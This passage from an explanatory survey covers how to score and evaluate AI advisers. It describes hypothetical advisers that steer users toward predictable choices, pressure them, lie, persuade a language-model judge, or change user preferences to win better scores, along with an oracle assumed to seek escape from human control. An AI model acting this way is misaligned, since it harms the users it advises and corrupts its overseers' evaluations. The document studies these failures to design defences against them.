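|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 95% | Ambitious | 0.194 | 0.258 |
| 20%, 95% | Safe | 0.089 | 0.508 |

Without the division, the lie more than halves the expected score. With the division, it nearly doubles it.

Keeping the adviser honest this way leaves users worse off. Taking the safe job 10% of the time gives them $0.9 \times 76 + 0.1 \times 48.5 = 73.25$ on average instead of 76, a loss of 2.75 per user. The loss falls entirely on the one user in ten whom the draw sends to the safe job, who gets 27.5 less on average. Lowering the chance to 1% cuts the average loss to 0.275 but makes the scores erratic. When a user takes the safe job and leaves it, the adviser's penalty is about 9 if the chance of that job was 10% and about 90 if it was 1%. As Hudson notes, very small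 probabilities therefore require very large amounts of training data.

The decision maker must also know the exact probabilities to divide by them. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't have to know how the decision maker sets the probabilities, as long as they trust that every action has a chance of being chosen. That trust may be hard to earn. If honest forecasts favor another job but the lottery picks the safe one, the user has a strong reason to ignore the lottery. An adviser who expects this faces the same incentives as in Hanson's market. A company testing two study plans on thousands of students could commit to a lottery more easily than one person choosing a career.

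Chen, Kash and colleagues avoid the lottery by asking a single expert for a recommendation instead of forecasts. The simplest version pays the expert in proportion to how well things turn out for the decision maker. An adviser paid this way would recommend the ambitious job, because 76 is more than 48.5, and would gain nothing from predictability. But the decision maker must put a value on every outcome, which the symmetric rules were designed to avoid. The user may also learn nothing about the 30% risk of leaving. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or how honestly they report it, which a very persuasive adviser might bring about.

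### Advisers who gain from the decision

So far the adviser has cared only about its score. Boutilier considers experts who also gain from what the decision maker does. In his example, the weather forecaster who advises the mayor is related to the owner of the banquet hall and gets a small kickback if the ceremony takes place there.

Suppose the mayor will use the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%. The forecaster receives a penalty equal to her Brier score, and a kickback of 0.10 if the mayor uses the hall. When the true chance of rain is 40%, her expected penalty for an honest forecast is 0.24. Saying "50%" raises the penalty to 0.25, but the kickback reduces her net loss to 0.15. She will exaggerate this way whenever the true chance is between about 18% and 50%.

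Boutilier's remedy is to pay the expert an amount that cancels the stake. If $B$ is what the expert gains from the decision and $C$ is what the decision maker pays, the expert's overall reward is

$$S = C + B.$$

The decision maker chooses $C$ so that $S$ is a proper scoring rule. Here the mayor could pay the forecaster an extra 0.10 whenever the ceremony is held in the park. The forecaster then gets 0.10 at either venue, so what she says affects only her Brier score. The mayor could instead deduct 0.10 whenever the ceremony is held in the hall, but a forecaster who expects to lose money may refuse to take part.

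To do this, the mayor must know how large the kickback is. If she believes it is 0.06 and pays that, the forecaster still has 0.04 to gain from the hall and will exaggerate whenever the true chance of rain is between 30% and 50%. Boutilier shows that limiting the decision maker's uncertainty about the stake also limits the expert's incentive to lie, the size of the lie and the harm to the decision. A steeper score helps too. If the mayor multiplied the Brier penalty by four, the forecaster, with the same 0.04 to gain, would exaggerate only between 40% and 50%. The steeper penalty is needed only near 50%, where a lie could change the decision.

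A recruiter who earns a commission on every ambitious job has the same motive as the weather forecaster but, unlike her, can also influence which job the candidate takes and therefore which forecast anyone can test. Paying an equal commission for the safe job would remove the recruiter's financial stake in the choice, but not this influence.

### Scoring advisers against each other

Hudson avoids both the lottery and the need to value outcomes by using two or more advisers. Each gives forecasts for every action, the user acts, and each adviser's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. With two advisers and the Brier score, adviser A receives

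$$S_A = (p_A - y)^2 - (p_B - y)^2,$$

where lower is better and both forecasts are for the action taken. Adviser B receives the same number with the opposite sign, so one can gain only what the other loses. Leading the user to a more predictable action now gains nothing, because it makes the event easier for both advisers by the same amount.

When the advisers disagree, one rule is for the user to believe the more favourable forecast for each action. In the job example, suppose both advisers falsely say that only 20% stay in the ambitious job. The user takes the safe job, and both advisers score zero. Either adviser could do better by telling the truth. If B says 70%, the user takes the ambitious job, where B's expected Brier score is 0.21 and A's is 0.46, so B wins by 0.25. Exaggerating a poor action also fails, because if the user takes it, the rival who told the truth about it wins.

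Hudson proves that with this rule, the advisers are honest about the best action and the user takes it in every equilibrium, where no adviser can gain by changing its own forecasts while the others keep theirs. With two advisers, the user can average the forecasts instead, given standard assumptions about the user's preferences. Any symmetric scoring rule that achieves this result must be zero-sum, so an accurate adviser trained in some other way is unlikely to have these incentives by chance.

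The advisers have no reason to lie about actions nobody takes, but they also have little reason to forecast their outcomes carefully. Always picking an action on which the advisers disagree would make honesty about every action strictly best, but the slightest noise in their forecasts would make the user take an arbitrary action. A better option is to choose at random among the actions the user would be willing to take if they knew the truth. This rewards honesty about those actions and, unlike the earlier lottery, never requires anyone to risk a disaster.

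Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A user chose actions using a model's forecasts, and training let the model improve its score by influencing that choice. Models trained on the ordinary score became the most accurate about whichever action the user took. Their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy and the user's results both kept rising. In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Their steering decreased more, and sooner, when two differing versions of their forecasts competed than when Hudson only removed the reward for steering.

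The proofs assume that all the advisers have the same information. That may be true of two copies of a model, but not of a recruiter and a former employee. In the experiments, Hudson made a model's two forecasts differ by randomly switching off parts of the network, and the method still worked, though this produces only mild disagreement. If two advisers share their information and the user can put a value on results, it is simpler to reward one adviser according to how its recommendation turns out and score the other on how well it forecasts what will follow. Joint scoring is better when nobody can supply those values.

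The actions must also be specific enough. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants without saying what he would order. An adviser could forecast that he won't enjoy his lunch, which leads him to order something cheap that he doesn't enjoy. Hudson shows that the user can search a very long list of detailed actions efficiently by repeatedly halving it. But no list of the user's actions includes what the adviser does later. Suppose adviser A forecasts that 95% of users will stay in the ambitious job, adviser B forecasts 70%, and A then pressures users until 95% do stay. A's expected Brier score is 0.0475 and B's is 0.11 (lower is better), so A wins by making its own forecast true.

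### Answers that nobody reads

An *AI oracle* is a system that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume, as a worst case, that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, has the goal of escaping human control, and has at least one possible answer that would let it escape. They propose rewarding it only for answers that nobody sees.

After the oracle has written its answer, a random draw decides what happens to it. In most cases the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally there is an *erasure*: nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the event and scores the forecast. Write $I_E = 1$ for an erasure and $0$ otherwise, and let $S$ be a proper scoring rule for the quantity $F$ and the answer $o$. The reward is

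$$R = I_E \, S(F, o).$$

The oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so it can't raise its reward by manipulating them. The answer can't affect $F$ when nobody reads it, so a proper scoring rule works as intended. The oracle does best by reporting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

To illustrate this, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors see a forecast, a company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 if the network publishes a forecast of 6, and its self-fulfilling forecast is 10.5. The network's error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong because profits came out 30% higher than forecast. The network had no incentive to find the self-fulfilling forecasts.

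This is a good way to get warnings. In the dam example, the oracle would say "90%" even though the owner will read the answer and make repairs. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that lead them to prevent what is predicted.

The method is less useful for someone choosing between jobs. An oracle asked whether a user will stay would answer "82.5%", the average for users who choose without advice, which isn't the chance for either job. We can learn about the ambitious job only if somebody takes it when the answer goes unread. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medicine, where asking whether a treatment will work is informative only if doctors try the treatment after the answer has been erased. The method then needs something like the random assignment that decision scoring rules need.

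Erasures also leave some users worse off. If 5% of users get no answer, they fare as unadvised users do, averaging 62.25 instead of 76, which lowers the overall average by about 0.7. The oracle learns only from those cases, so a thousand scored forecasts require 20,000 users. After an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. The automatic scoring must also be impossible to manipulate. The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids real erasures by having them happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. The forecasts then depend on how well the system can model a world in which nobody reads them.

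For questions whose answers people will act on, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest restricting the oracle to a short list of safe answers. They recommend avoiding questions where an answer could make an unlikely outcome likely. If the question is which research project to fund, they propose funding the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does. This comparison comes closer to measuring how useful the advice is than any accuracy score does, and people can use their judgement to compare the projects when no measurement exists.

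### Keeping advice out of its own grade

Much advice has no outcome as clear as rain or a company's profit, so someone, increasingly a language model, must judge whether the plan worked. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) studies what happens when the adviser's report influences the judge. The paper is a single-author theoretical preprint from July that suggests experiments but reports none.

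Its main example is an online marketplace where AI agents compete to move a company's software to a new system. Each agent sends a report with its plan, claims and forecasts. A developer could ask one language model to read the reports, choose a provider, decide later whether the work succeeded and set the payment. A persuasive report might then both win the contract and raise the grade for the finished work.

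Della Penna wants to keep the first kind of influence and block the second, which he calls *settlement factorization*. The company may use every report to choose a provider, but it must grade each provider on evidence that the provider's own report can't alter once the choice is made, such as hidden tests, later audits or other providers' assessments. Giving a model two separate prompts doesn't achieve this if the judge still sees the report or a summary based on it.

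In practice some influence will remain. Della Penna measures this *leakage*, $\varepsilon$, by comparing the grades that the real process gives with those from a reference process that the report can't influence. For a pass-or-fail grade, $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference in the chance of a pass, with the decision and all other evidence held fixed. Three more quantities matter:

- $\gamma$ is the truthful margin: how much more an adviser expects to earn from faithful advice than from the most tempting alternative, under the reference process.
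- $D$ is the most the adviser could gain outside the payment by misleading the decision maker, for instance by winning a contract.
- $L$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payment.

Faithful advice is guaranteed to be the adviser's best policy if

$$\gamma > D + 2L\varepsilon.$$

The factor of 2 appears because leakage can lower the expected payment for faithful advice by up to $L\varepsilon$ and raise the expected payment for misleading advice by the same amount. Della Penna constructs a case in which both happen, so no smaller factor would be safe in general.

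Suppose payments range from \$0 to \$1,000, faithful advice earns \$150 more than the best alternative, and misleading the company is worth \$50 to the adviser. With leakage of 4 percentage points, the right-hand side is $50 + 2 \times 1000 \times 0.04 = 130$, so the guarantee holds. With leakage of 6 points it is 170, so the payments no longer guarantee faithful advice, though the adviser may still give it.

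The company can restore the guarantee either by doubling all the payments or by using the reference process for a random share of cases. Doubling the payments raises the margin to \$300 and the right-hand side to only \$290, because the outside gain stays at \$50. At 8 points of leakage, scaling up the payments would never work, because the leakage term (\$160) already exceeds the margin (\$150) and both grow at the same rate. At 6 points of leakage, the random share must be just over one case in six. The adviser must not be able to affect which cases are chosen.

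Many organisations have no reference process. Della Penna shows how to build one, which he calls a *ghost reference*. The judge runs as before, with the same decision and other evidence, but it receives a substitute for the adviser's report, drawn at random from a collection the organisation fixed in advance. The resulting grade can't depend on what the adviser wrote, so comparing it with the real grade shows the report's influence. If a provider's work passes 70% of the time when the judge reads the real report and 60% of the time when it reads substitutes, the leakage is at least 10 points. Della Penna proves that leakage measured against a ghost is at most twice what the best possible reference would give.

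A ghost reference is free of the adviser's influence, but it can still be wrong. A judge that is careless or prefers a certain kind of project will have the same flaw when it reads the substitutes. Tests of this kind also can't prove that leakage is small, because an untried report might influence the judge more. To guarantee a limit on leakage, Della Penna uses *differential privacy*, which adds random noise so that changing one input can barely change the odds of any result. The noise also makes the grade less informative, which reduces the margin for faithful advice.

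This arrangement can't replace the other repairs. Della Penna assumes the truthful margin and relies on methods such as decision scoring, compensation or joint scoring to create it. Suppose a developer grades the safe-choice adviser from payroll records, which no report can alter. The leakage is zero, but the adviser still gets its excellent score by sending people to the predictable job.

### True forecasts with a poor recommendation

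An adviser can give honest forecasts for both jobs and still recommend the worse one. A rule that scores only the forecasts doesn't penalize the bad recommendation. A user who knows what each outcome is worth can ignore the recommendation, but many people ask for advice because they don't know, or because they want someone else to weigh the outcomes for them.

Rewarding honest forecasts doesn't prevent an adviser from acting harmfully afterwards either. Dividing each job's score by the probability that the user takes that job removes the reward for steering users between jobs, since the expected total covers both jobs whichever one they take. But if the adviser is ready to pressure users who want to leave the ambitious job, a 95% chance of staying is an accurate forecast for both jobs. The adviser's expected total then falls from 0.258 to 0.095, where lower is better. Coaching users instead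 lowers it only to 0.175, so the retention adviser scores better than the coaching adviser.

In 2009, Shi, Conitzer and Guo studied forecasters who can act on the world. According to Chen, Kash and colleagues, the three designed scoring rules that give such forecasters an incentive to take only helpful actions. Those rules depend on what the decision maker values. For the two jobs, somebody would have to specify that a user who stays willingly counts as 100 and one who stays under pressure counts as 10, and then find out which users stayed willingly.

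## Judging advice by how the user would have fared without it

Once somebody has put a value on every outcome, we can judge an adviser more directly, by how much better or worse its users fare because of it. The *counterfactual welfare effect* is how the user fares with the advice minus how the same user would have fared under a stated alternative, called the *baseline*. Write $U(m)$ for how the user fares after receiving advice $m$, including the results of anything the adviser does later, and $U(b)$ for how the same user would fare under the baseline $b$. The expected effect is

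$$W=\mathbb{E}[U(m)]-\mathbb{E}[U(b)].$$

In the worked example, suppose the baseline is no adviser. Users without an adviser choose each job half the time, so they average $0.5 \times 76 + 0.5 \times 48.5 = 62.25$.

| Adviser | Expected value to the user | Total | Effect compared with no advice | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.70 × 100 + 0.30 × 20 | 76 | +13.75 | 0.21 |
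| Safe-choice | 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 20 | 48.5 | −13.75 | 0.0475 |
| Coaching | 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 20 | 88 | +25.75 | 0.1275 |
| Retention | 0.70 × 100 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 | 73.5 | +11.25 | 0.0475 |

Ranking the advisers by welfare instead of accuracy changes their order. The coaching adviser now comes first, followed by the candid, retention and safe-choice advisers. The safe-choice adviser's users would do better with no adviser, even though 95% of them stay in their jobs as forecast.

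The retention adviser still looks good, at 11.25 points better than no advice. But all of that gain comes from its recommendation. Without the pressure on users who want to leave, the same recommendation would have been worth 76, which is 2.5 points more.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose an ordinary careers adviser recommends the ambitious job to 80% of users and the safe job to the rest, then leaves them alone. Their users average 70.5. The four advisers then compare with four possible baselines as follows:

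| Baseline | Candid | Safe-choice | Coaching | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice (62.25) | +13.75 | −13.75 | +25.75 | +11.25 |
| Ordinary advice (70.5) | +5.5 | −22 | +17.5 | +3 |
| Best available advice (88) | −12 | −39.5 | 0 | −14.5 |
| Same recommendation, nothing afterwards | 0 | 0 | +12 | −2.5 |

The right baseline is no advice for someone who has nobody else to ask, and ordinary advice for someone deciding whether to switch advisers. A developer might use the best available advice to see how much an adviser could improve, though almost every adviser will fall short of it. Whichever baseline is used, the same number is subtracted from every adviser's score, so the choice can change whether an adviser beats the baseline but not how advisers rank.

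The last baseline removes only the adviser's later behaviour, and only the retention adviser fails against it. The safe-choice adviser scores zero because its fault lies in the recommendation. To measure that fault, we must compare its advice with what it would have recommended if it had cared about users rather than predictability, which gives −27.5. An evaluator therefore needs to suspect a particular act before choosing this kind of baseline.

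The right baseline can also depend on what the adviser owes the user. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, discuss a woman who doesn't give a man a set of golf clubs. He would have been happier with them, but most people wouldn't say she harmed him. If she is a shop clerk and he has already paid for the clubs, however, she has harmed him, because we then compare her behaviour with handing them over. Likewise, a stranger who doesn't mention a better job merely fails to help, while a paid adviser who doesn't mention it arguably harms the client, who had a right to expect ordinary advice.

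A related puzzle arises when somebody else would have done the same harm. If a thief robs a man moments before a second thief would have, the man is no worse off than he would have been without the first thief. Richens and colleagues hold the second thief's actual behaviour fixed, so they compare the robbery with a world in which nobody robs the man. The retention adviser might also argue that employers would have pressured its users anyway. If we hold the employers' actual behaviour fixed, the loss of 2.5 points remains. This isn't always the right comparison, because some acts are worth doing for what they prevent other people from doing.

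In one real case, the verdict on financial advice depends on the baseline. Brokers often earn more commission from some funds, which gives them a reason to recommend those funds. Chalmers and Reuter (2020), in *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?*, studied a retirement plan for employees of Oregon's public universities. Until November 2007, members could invest through a provider whose brokers made recommendations in person, or choose for themselves from another provider's menu. The menu's default was a money market fund, which holds safe, short-term debt. After that, new members could no longer use the brokers, and a new provider offered them a default target date fund, which chooses a mix of investments to suit the year the member expects to retire.

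The brokers' advice could be worth having compared with a money market fund, because it led people to put more money into shares. Shares usually earn more over the long run, though the clients also paid higher commissions. But the advice looked poor compared with target date funds. Chalmers and Reuter found that the clients would have earned significantly more after fees, and more for the risk they took, in target date funds suited to their age.

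They had good reason to think that many clients would have chosen such a fund without a broker. Among new members whose characteristics suggested they most wanted advice, 47.5% invested in one after the brokers left, compared with 28.7% of those who seemed to want it least. Comparing broker clients directly with people who invested alone would have been misleading, because the clients tended to be younger, less well paid and less educated.

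The baseline also differs from person to person. Reuter has since argued that households with little financial knowledge are more likely to benefit from advice, possibly even from conflicted advice, but are also the least likely to notice misconduct. Regulators should therefore consider how different groups would have invested without advice.

### Averages that hide harm

Nobody can observe the effect of advice on a single user's welfare, because the same user can't both receive the advice and go without it. A trial that withholds advice at random can estimate the average effect, but advice can harm some users even when that average is positive.

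Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But the first treatment kills nobody, while half of the patients killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it.

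To measure this, they count losses and gains separately. *Counterfactual harm*, $h$, is the average amount by which users do worse than under the baseline, counting users who do better as zero. The benefit, $g$, is the average amount by which users do better:

$$h=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\,U(b)-U(m)\}\big],\qquad g=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\,U(m)-U(b)\}\big],\qquad W=g-h.$$

If surviving counts as 1 and dying as 0, the gentler treatment has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm. The other treatment has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so both have a welfare effect of 0.3.

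Even the candid adviser harms some users compared with no advice. Half of the adviser's users would have taken the ambitious job anyway, so the advice changes nothing for them. In the other half, it harms those who leave the ambitious job but would have stayed in the safe one, because they get 20 instead of 50. If the two halves are otherwise alike, 30% of this half leave the ambitious job, and between 0% and 5% of the half would have left both jobs. The advice therefore harms between 25% and 30% of this half, or 12.5% to 15% of all users. Averaged over all users, the harm is between 3.75 and 4.5 and the benefit is between 17.5 and 18.25, with a net benefit of 13.75 in every case.

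A larger trial wouldn't narrow this range. As *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains, a trial shows how outcomes are distributed with and without treatment, but not which two outcomes belong to the same person. Knowing more about the people can narrow the range. *What's the Harm?* (2022) derives the narrowest possible range for the share of people harmed, given all that researchers knew about them beforehand. For example, if a questionnaire could pick out the 5% of users who would leave either job, we would know that the candid adviser harms exactly 12.5%. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) finds such ranges by sorting people into four groups and applies the method to an AIDS trial.

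Data from outside a trial sometimes help too. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) reanalyses a medical example in which the trial data were consistent with no harm to anyone, but adding non-experimental data showed that the probability of harm was exactly 21%. The paper attributes the exact figure to hidden regularities in the example and notes that such data don't generally give one.

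People can also disagree about whether harm should count for more than an equal benefit. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors consistently prefer the treatment that never kills anyone. But a patient who can't know in advance how they will respond has an 80% chance of surviving with either treatment, so they may not care which they get.

For anyone who wants to give harm extra weight, Richens and colleagues propose subtracting $\lambda h$ from the expected value, where $\lambda$ measures the decision maker's aversion to harm. With this penalty, the candid adviser is still better than no adviser unless each point of harm counts for more than about four points of benefit. In other cases, giving up a little benefit prevents a lot of harm. Using a model built from trials of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a dose slightly below the most effective one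 reduced expected harm by 90% and average benefit by only 2%.

### Good advice that turns out badly

Three in ten of the candid adviser's users leave the job and end up with 20, but their expected outcome was still better with the advice than without it. To allow for bad luck, we should judge advice by its expected value, given what the adviser could have known at the time, and look at many users rather than one. In a trial with the usual 5% significance level, a little over 90 users with the candid adviser and as many without would give an 80% chance of detecting the adviser's benefit. Detecting the 2.5-point loss from the retention adviser's pressure would take about 3,750 users in each group. It would take far fewer if the researchers had recorded which users wanted to leave, since the pressure affects only those users.

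The same problem affects AI systems that learn from results. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, points out that standard methods give the same feedback to two attempts with the same outcome, whatever the agent expected. An agent that succeeds by luck therefore gets as much credit as one that had good reason to expect success. To tell the two apart, a developer needs a record of what the agent expected before it saw the result.

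An adviser can also go wrong by trying too hard to avoid bad luck. Richens and colleagues imagine an investor with \$80 in shares and an expected return of \$100, with a standard deviation of \$100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed \$10, or cancel the investment and return the \$80. An assistant that maximises the expected return will multiply the investment by 20, which would turn a loss of \$100 into one of \$2,000.

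If the assistant instead penalises variation in the return, it never makes the clever trade. It shrinks or cancels the investment, because it doesn't distinguish losses it causes from those the market would have caused anyway. An assistant that penalises only harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never reduces the expected return, and it makes the clever trade if it is averse enough to harm.

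### Advice that changes what the user wants

Advice can change what people value, so the scale for measuring outcomes may not stay fixed, as it has so far. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn to soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging her to eat well, because soothing works better. Alice then ends up truly satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

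The retention adviser could use the same method. It could persuade the reluctant 25 users in every hundred that this was the job they had always wanted, instead of pressuring them. If they then valued staying at 100, the adviser's average would rise from 73.5 to 96, above the coaching adviser's 88. But those users would be no better off by the standards they held when they asked for advice.

Carroll and colleagues define influence on preferences by comparing how they change with the system and how they would have changed if it had done nothing. They then examine eight answers to the question of whose standards should count, and find a weakness in each. Five of them are:

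| Standard for judging the outcome | Weakness |
|---|---|
| What the user wants at each moment | Rewards changing the user into someone easier to please |
| What the user wants at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so it rewards such changes even more |
| What the user wanted at the start | Can keep people from changing their minds for good reasons |
| What the user would have come to want without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on how they would have developed alone |
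| Every set of wants the user could come to have | Often rules out doing anything |

Their example of Bob shows how quickly the first two fail. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and rates the first one the AI shows him at −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. Showing him conspiracy theories counts as a net benefit from the third one onwards if we add up his ratings at the time, and from the first if we judge them all by what he wants at the end.

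Relying on what people originally wanted can also go wrong. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he will dislike the life once he has it.

The most cautious answer requires advice to do at least as well as no advice by every standard the user could come to hold. Suppose some users could come to value a quiet life, so that staying is worth 100 in the safe job and 50 in the ambitious one. By that standard, the ambitious job is worth 41 on average, the safe job 96 and choosing without advice 68.5. The adviser then can't recommend either job, because recommending the ambitious one does worse than no advice by the new standard and recommending the safe one does worse by the old. It could still coach users who have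 chosen the ambitious job themselves, because coaching raises the average from 76 to 88 by the old standard and from 41 to 45.5 by the new one.

This restriction suits an adviser that can change people's values a great deal, but it would stop a teacher or a therapist from doing much of their work. Carroll and colleagues think there may be no single correct standard, but they note that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without one. In practice, an evaluator can measure the welfare effect twice, by the standards the user held before the advice and by those they held after it. If the two results disagree, the evaluator should find out how the change came about before counting it as a benefit.

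### Lies that leave users better off

Suppose an adviser falsely tells every user that the employer offering the safe job is about to close. The users all take the ambitious job and average 76, so the lie affects welfare as much as the candid adviser's recommendation does. A test that measures only how users fare can't distinguish the two.

Part of the answer is to count all the effects of the lie. Honest forecasts let users choose according to their own values, which the adviser may not know. If a fifth of users already value a quiet life, they will choose the safe job when they hear honest forecasts for both jobs. The average is then $0.8 \times 76 + 0.2 \times 96 = 80$. With the lie, everyone takes the ambitious job, and the average falls to $0.8 \times 76 + 0.2 \times 41 = 69$. Users who discover the lie may also ignore good advice later.

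But this answer is incomplete, because the lie would still pass if the adviser knew every user's values perfectly and nobody ever found out. Anyone who thinks the lie would be wrong even then has to judge how the adviser influences people as well as how those people fare.

### Waiting for the outcome before asking for feedback

A developer can bring users' results into training by asking for feedback after the outcome. Liang and colleagues did this with the shopping chatbots described earlier, and call their method *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, or RLHS. Immediate feedback depends on the customer's prediction of the outcome, and the chatbot can make that prediction too optimistic.

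Let $s$ stand for the facts about the world, such as the features of each television, and $z$ for the customer's state of mind after the conversation. Let $\mathrm{EU}(s,z)$ be how well the customer can expect to fare, given both. In the framework of Liang and colleagues, the two kinds of feedback estimate

$$\text{foresight: } \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(z)}\big[\mathrm{EU}(s,z)\big],\qquad \text{hindsight: } \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[\mathrm{EU}(s,z)\big].$$

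Here $b(z)$ is the customer's belief about the facts, and the chatbot can change that belief. $P$ is a simulator's estimate of the facts, which the developer keeps separate from the conversation. In both cases the chatbot's words influence what the customer buys. But with hindsight, a false claim about 8K resolution no longer earns a good rating, because the customer learns the truth before rating the chatbot. The simulator may be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't gain by misleading the customer about facts that the simulator supplies.

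In each training example, a language model played the customer, who couldn't see the products' features and had to ask the chatbot about them. The simulated customer then chose one of three products or none, and a language model supplied the consequences. Finally, the simulated customer picked the better of two such experiences. The customer learned only some of the facts about the outcome in the *partial hindsight* version, as people usually do in real life, and all of them in the *oracle hindsight* version.

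Liang and colleagues also calculated a true utility for each customer. It is −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. These are the results for one small language model, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
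|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by a much larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback were almost perfectly satisfied but would have done much better to buy nothing. Hindsight training fixed most of this, even with the weaker simulator, although the average customer still did only slightly better than by buying nothing. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern for chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses. They also ran tests for made-up facts on a chatbot trained only on shopping. Hindsight training raised its average score from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate feedback lowered it to 0.43.

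The study with 200 people used ten shopping scenarios and chatbot replies written in advance. True utility was −0.16 for people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 0.43 for those who used the one trained with hindsight. People's immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but there was no significant correlation for the other.

Televisions reveal their faults quickly, but careers don't. Liang and colleagues prove that when someone compares two advisers after $N$ steps, the error from ignoring everything later is at most

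$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest values a step can have. Suppose each month in a job is worth between 0 and 1 and counts for 90% as much as the month before. The job can then be worth at most 10 in total. Asking for feedback after a year leaves an error of up to 2.5, and waiting three years reduces this to 0.2. Few developers could wait that long, which is why simulation is attractive.

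Later research supports the diagnosis more clearly than the remedy. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), by an overlapping group of researchers, measured how often language models make statements without regard for the truth. Using the shopping data and other tests, it found that standard training on human feedback made models do this significantly more often.

Other work suggests that the quality of the simulation matters. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared assistants trained on whole conversations with simulated users to one trained on feedback on single replies. The assistants trained on whole conversations consistently matched or outperformed the other only when the simulator was sufficiently human-like. RLHS also depends on simulated people behaving like real ones, though the experiment didn't test hindsight feedback.

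Developers can instead use real outcomes when they have them, as *Future-as-Label* (2026) does by training forecasters on past events. An adviser's users would also supply real outcomes, but the adviser would have helped cause them.

### What hindsight leaves out

In hindsight, users can learn what happened to them, but not what would have happened otherwise. In the study with real participants, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't know whether the chatbot had talked them out of a television that would have suited them. Zero on the utility scale means that a person bought nothing. It is not a measure of how people would have fared without a chatbot, since they might have bought something good or bad.

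Counting regrets can therefore misidentify which adviser does more harm. Of every hundred users, thirty leave the job the candid adviser recommended, and five leave the job the safe-choice adviser recommended. Suppose these are the users who regret taking the advice. Compared with no advice, the candid adviser harms between 12.5 and 15 users in every hundred, because half of those who leave would have taken the job anyway. The safe-choice adviser harms 35, who would otherwise have taken the ambitious job and stayed. Most of these 35 never learn that the advice harmed them, because they are still in the safe job and it has turned out as the adviser predicted.

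Hindsight feedback would better expose the retention adviser, since the 25 users who stay reluctantly know they are unhappy. But the adviser could still try to change what those users want. Liang and colleagues treat the customer's preferences as fixed, so their method removes the reward for misleading customers about the facts, but not the reward for talking them out of wanting 8K resolution.

A developer could extend the method by simulating each user's life twice, with the advice and without it, and asking for feedback on the difference. This is fairly easy for televisions, because the features of the products the customer didn't buy are already on record. For a job the user never took, the simulator would have to invent a year of the user's life, and the developer could check its average predictions only against real people who had gone without the advice.

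## What trials of AI advice have measured

Several research teams have compared AI advisers with human ones, or people who had AI advice with people who didn't. They have measured how highly people rate the advice, how much it changes what they do, and how they fare afterwards. An adviser can do well on any one of these measures and badly on the others.

### Advice that people rate highly

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which had 210 participants across two studies, measured only people's opinions of advice. For each of 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum about self-discipline, the researchers collected the most upvoted reply, another popular reply, and answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. Teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and other people used to giving advice then ranked the replies without knowing who had written them. They ranked the AI replies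 higher, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. But nobody in the study tried the advice, so the rankings for long-term benefit are themselves forecasts.

Asking users instead of experts leaves the same problem if they are asked too early. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial, offered to 5,960 American adults, of chatbots that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Users of the specialised chatbots more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask than users of a plain one. Participants answered the survey right after the chat, before seeing the doctor.

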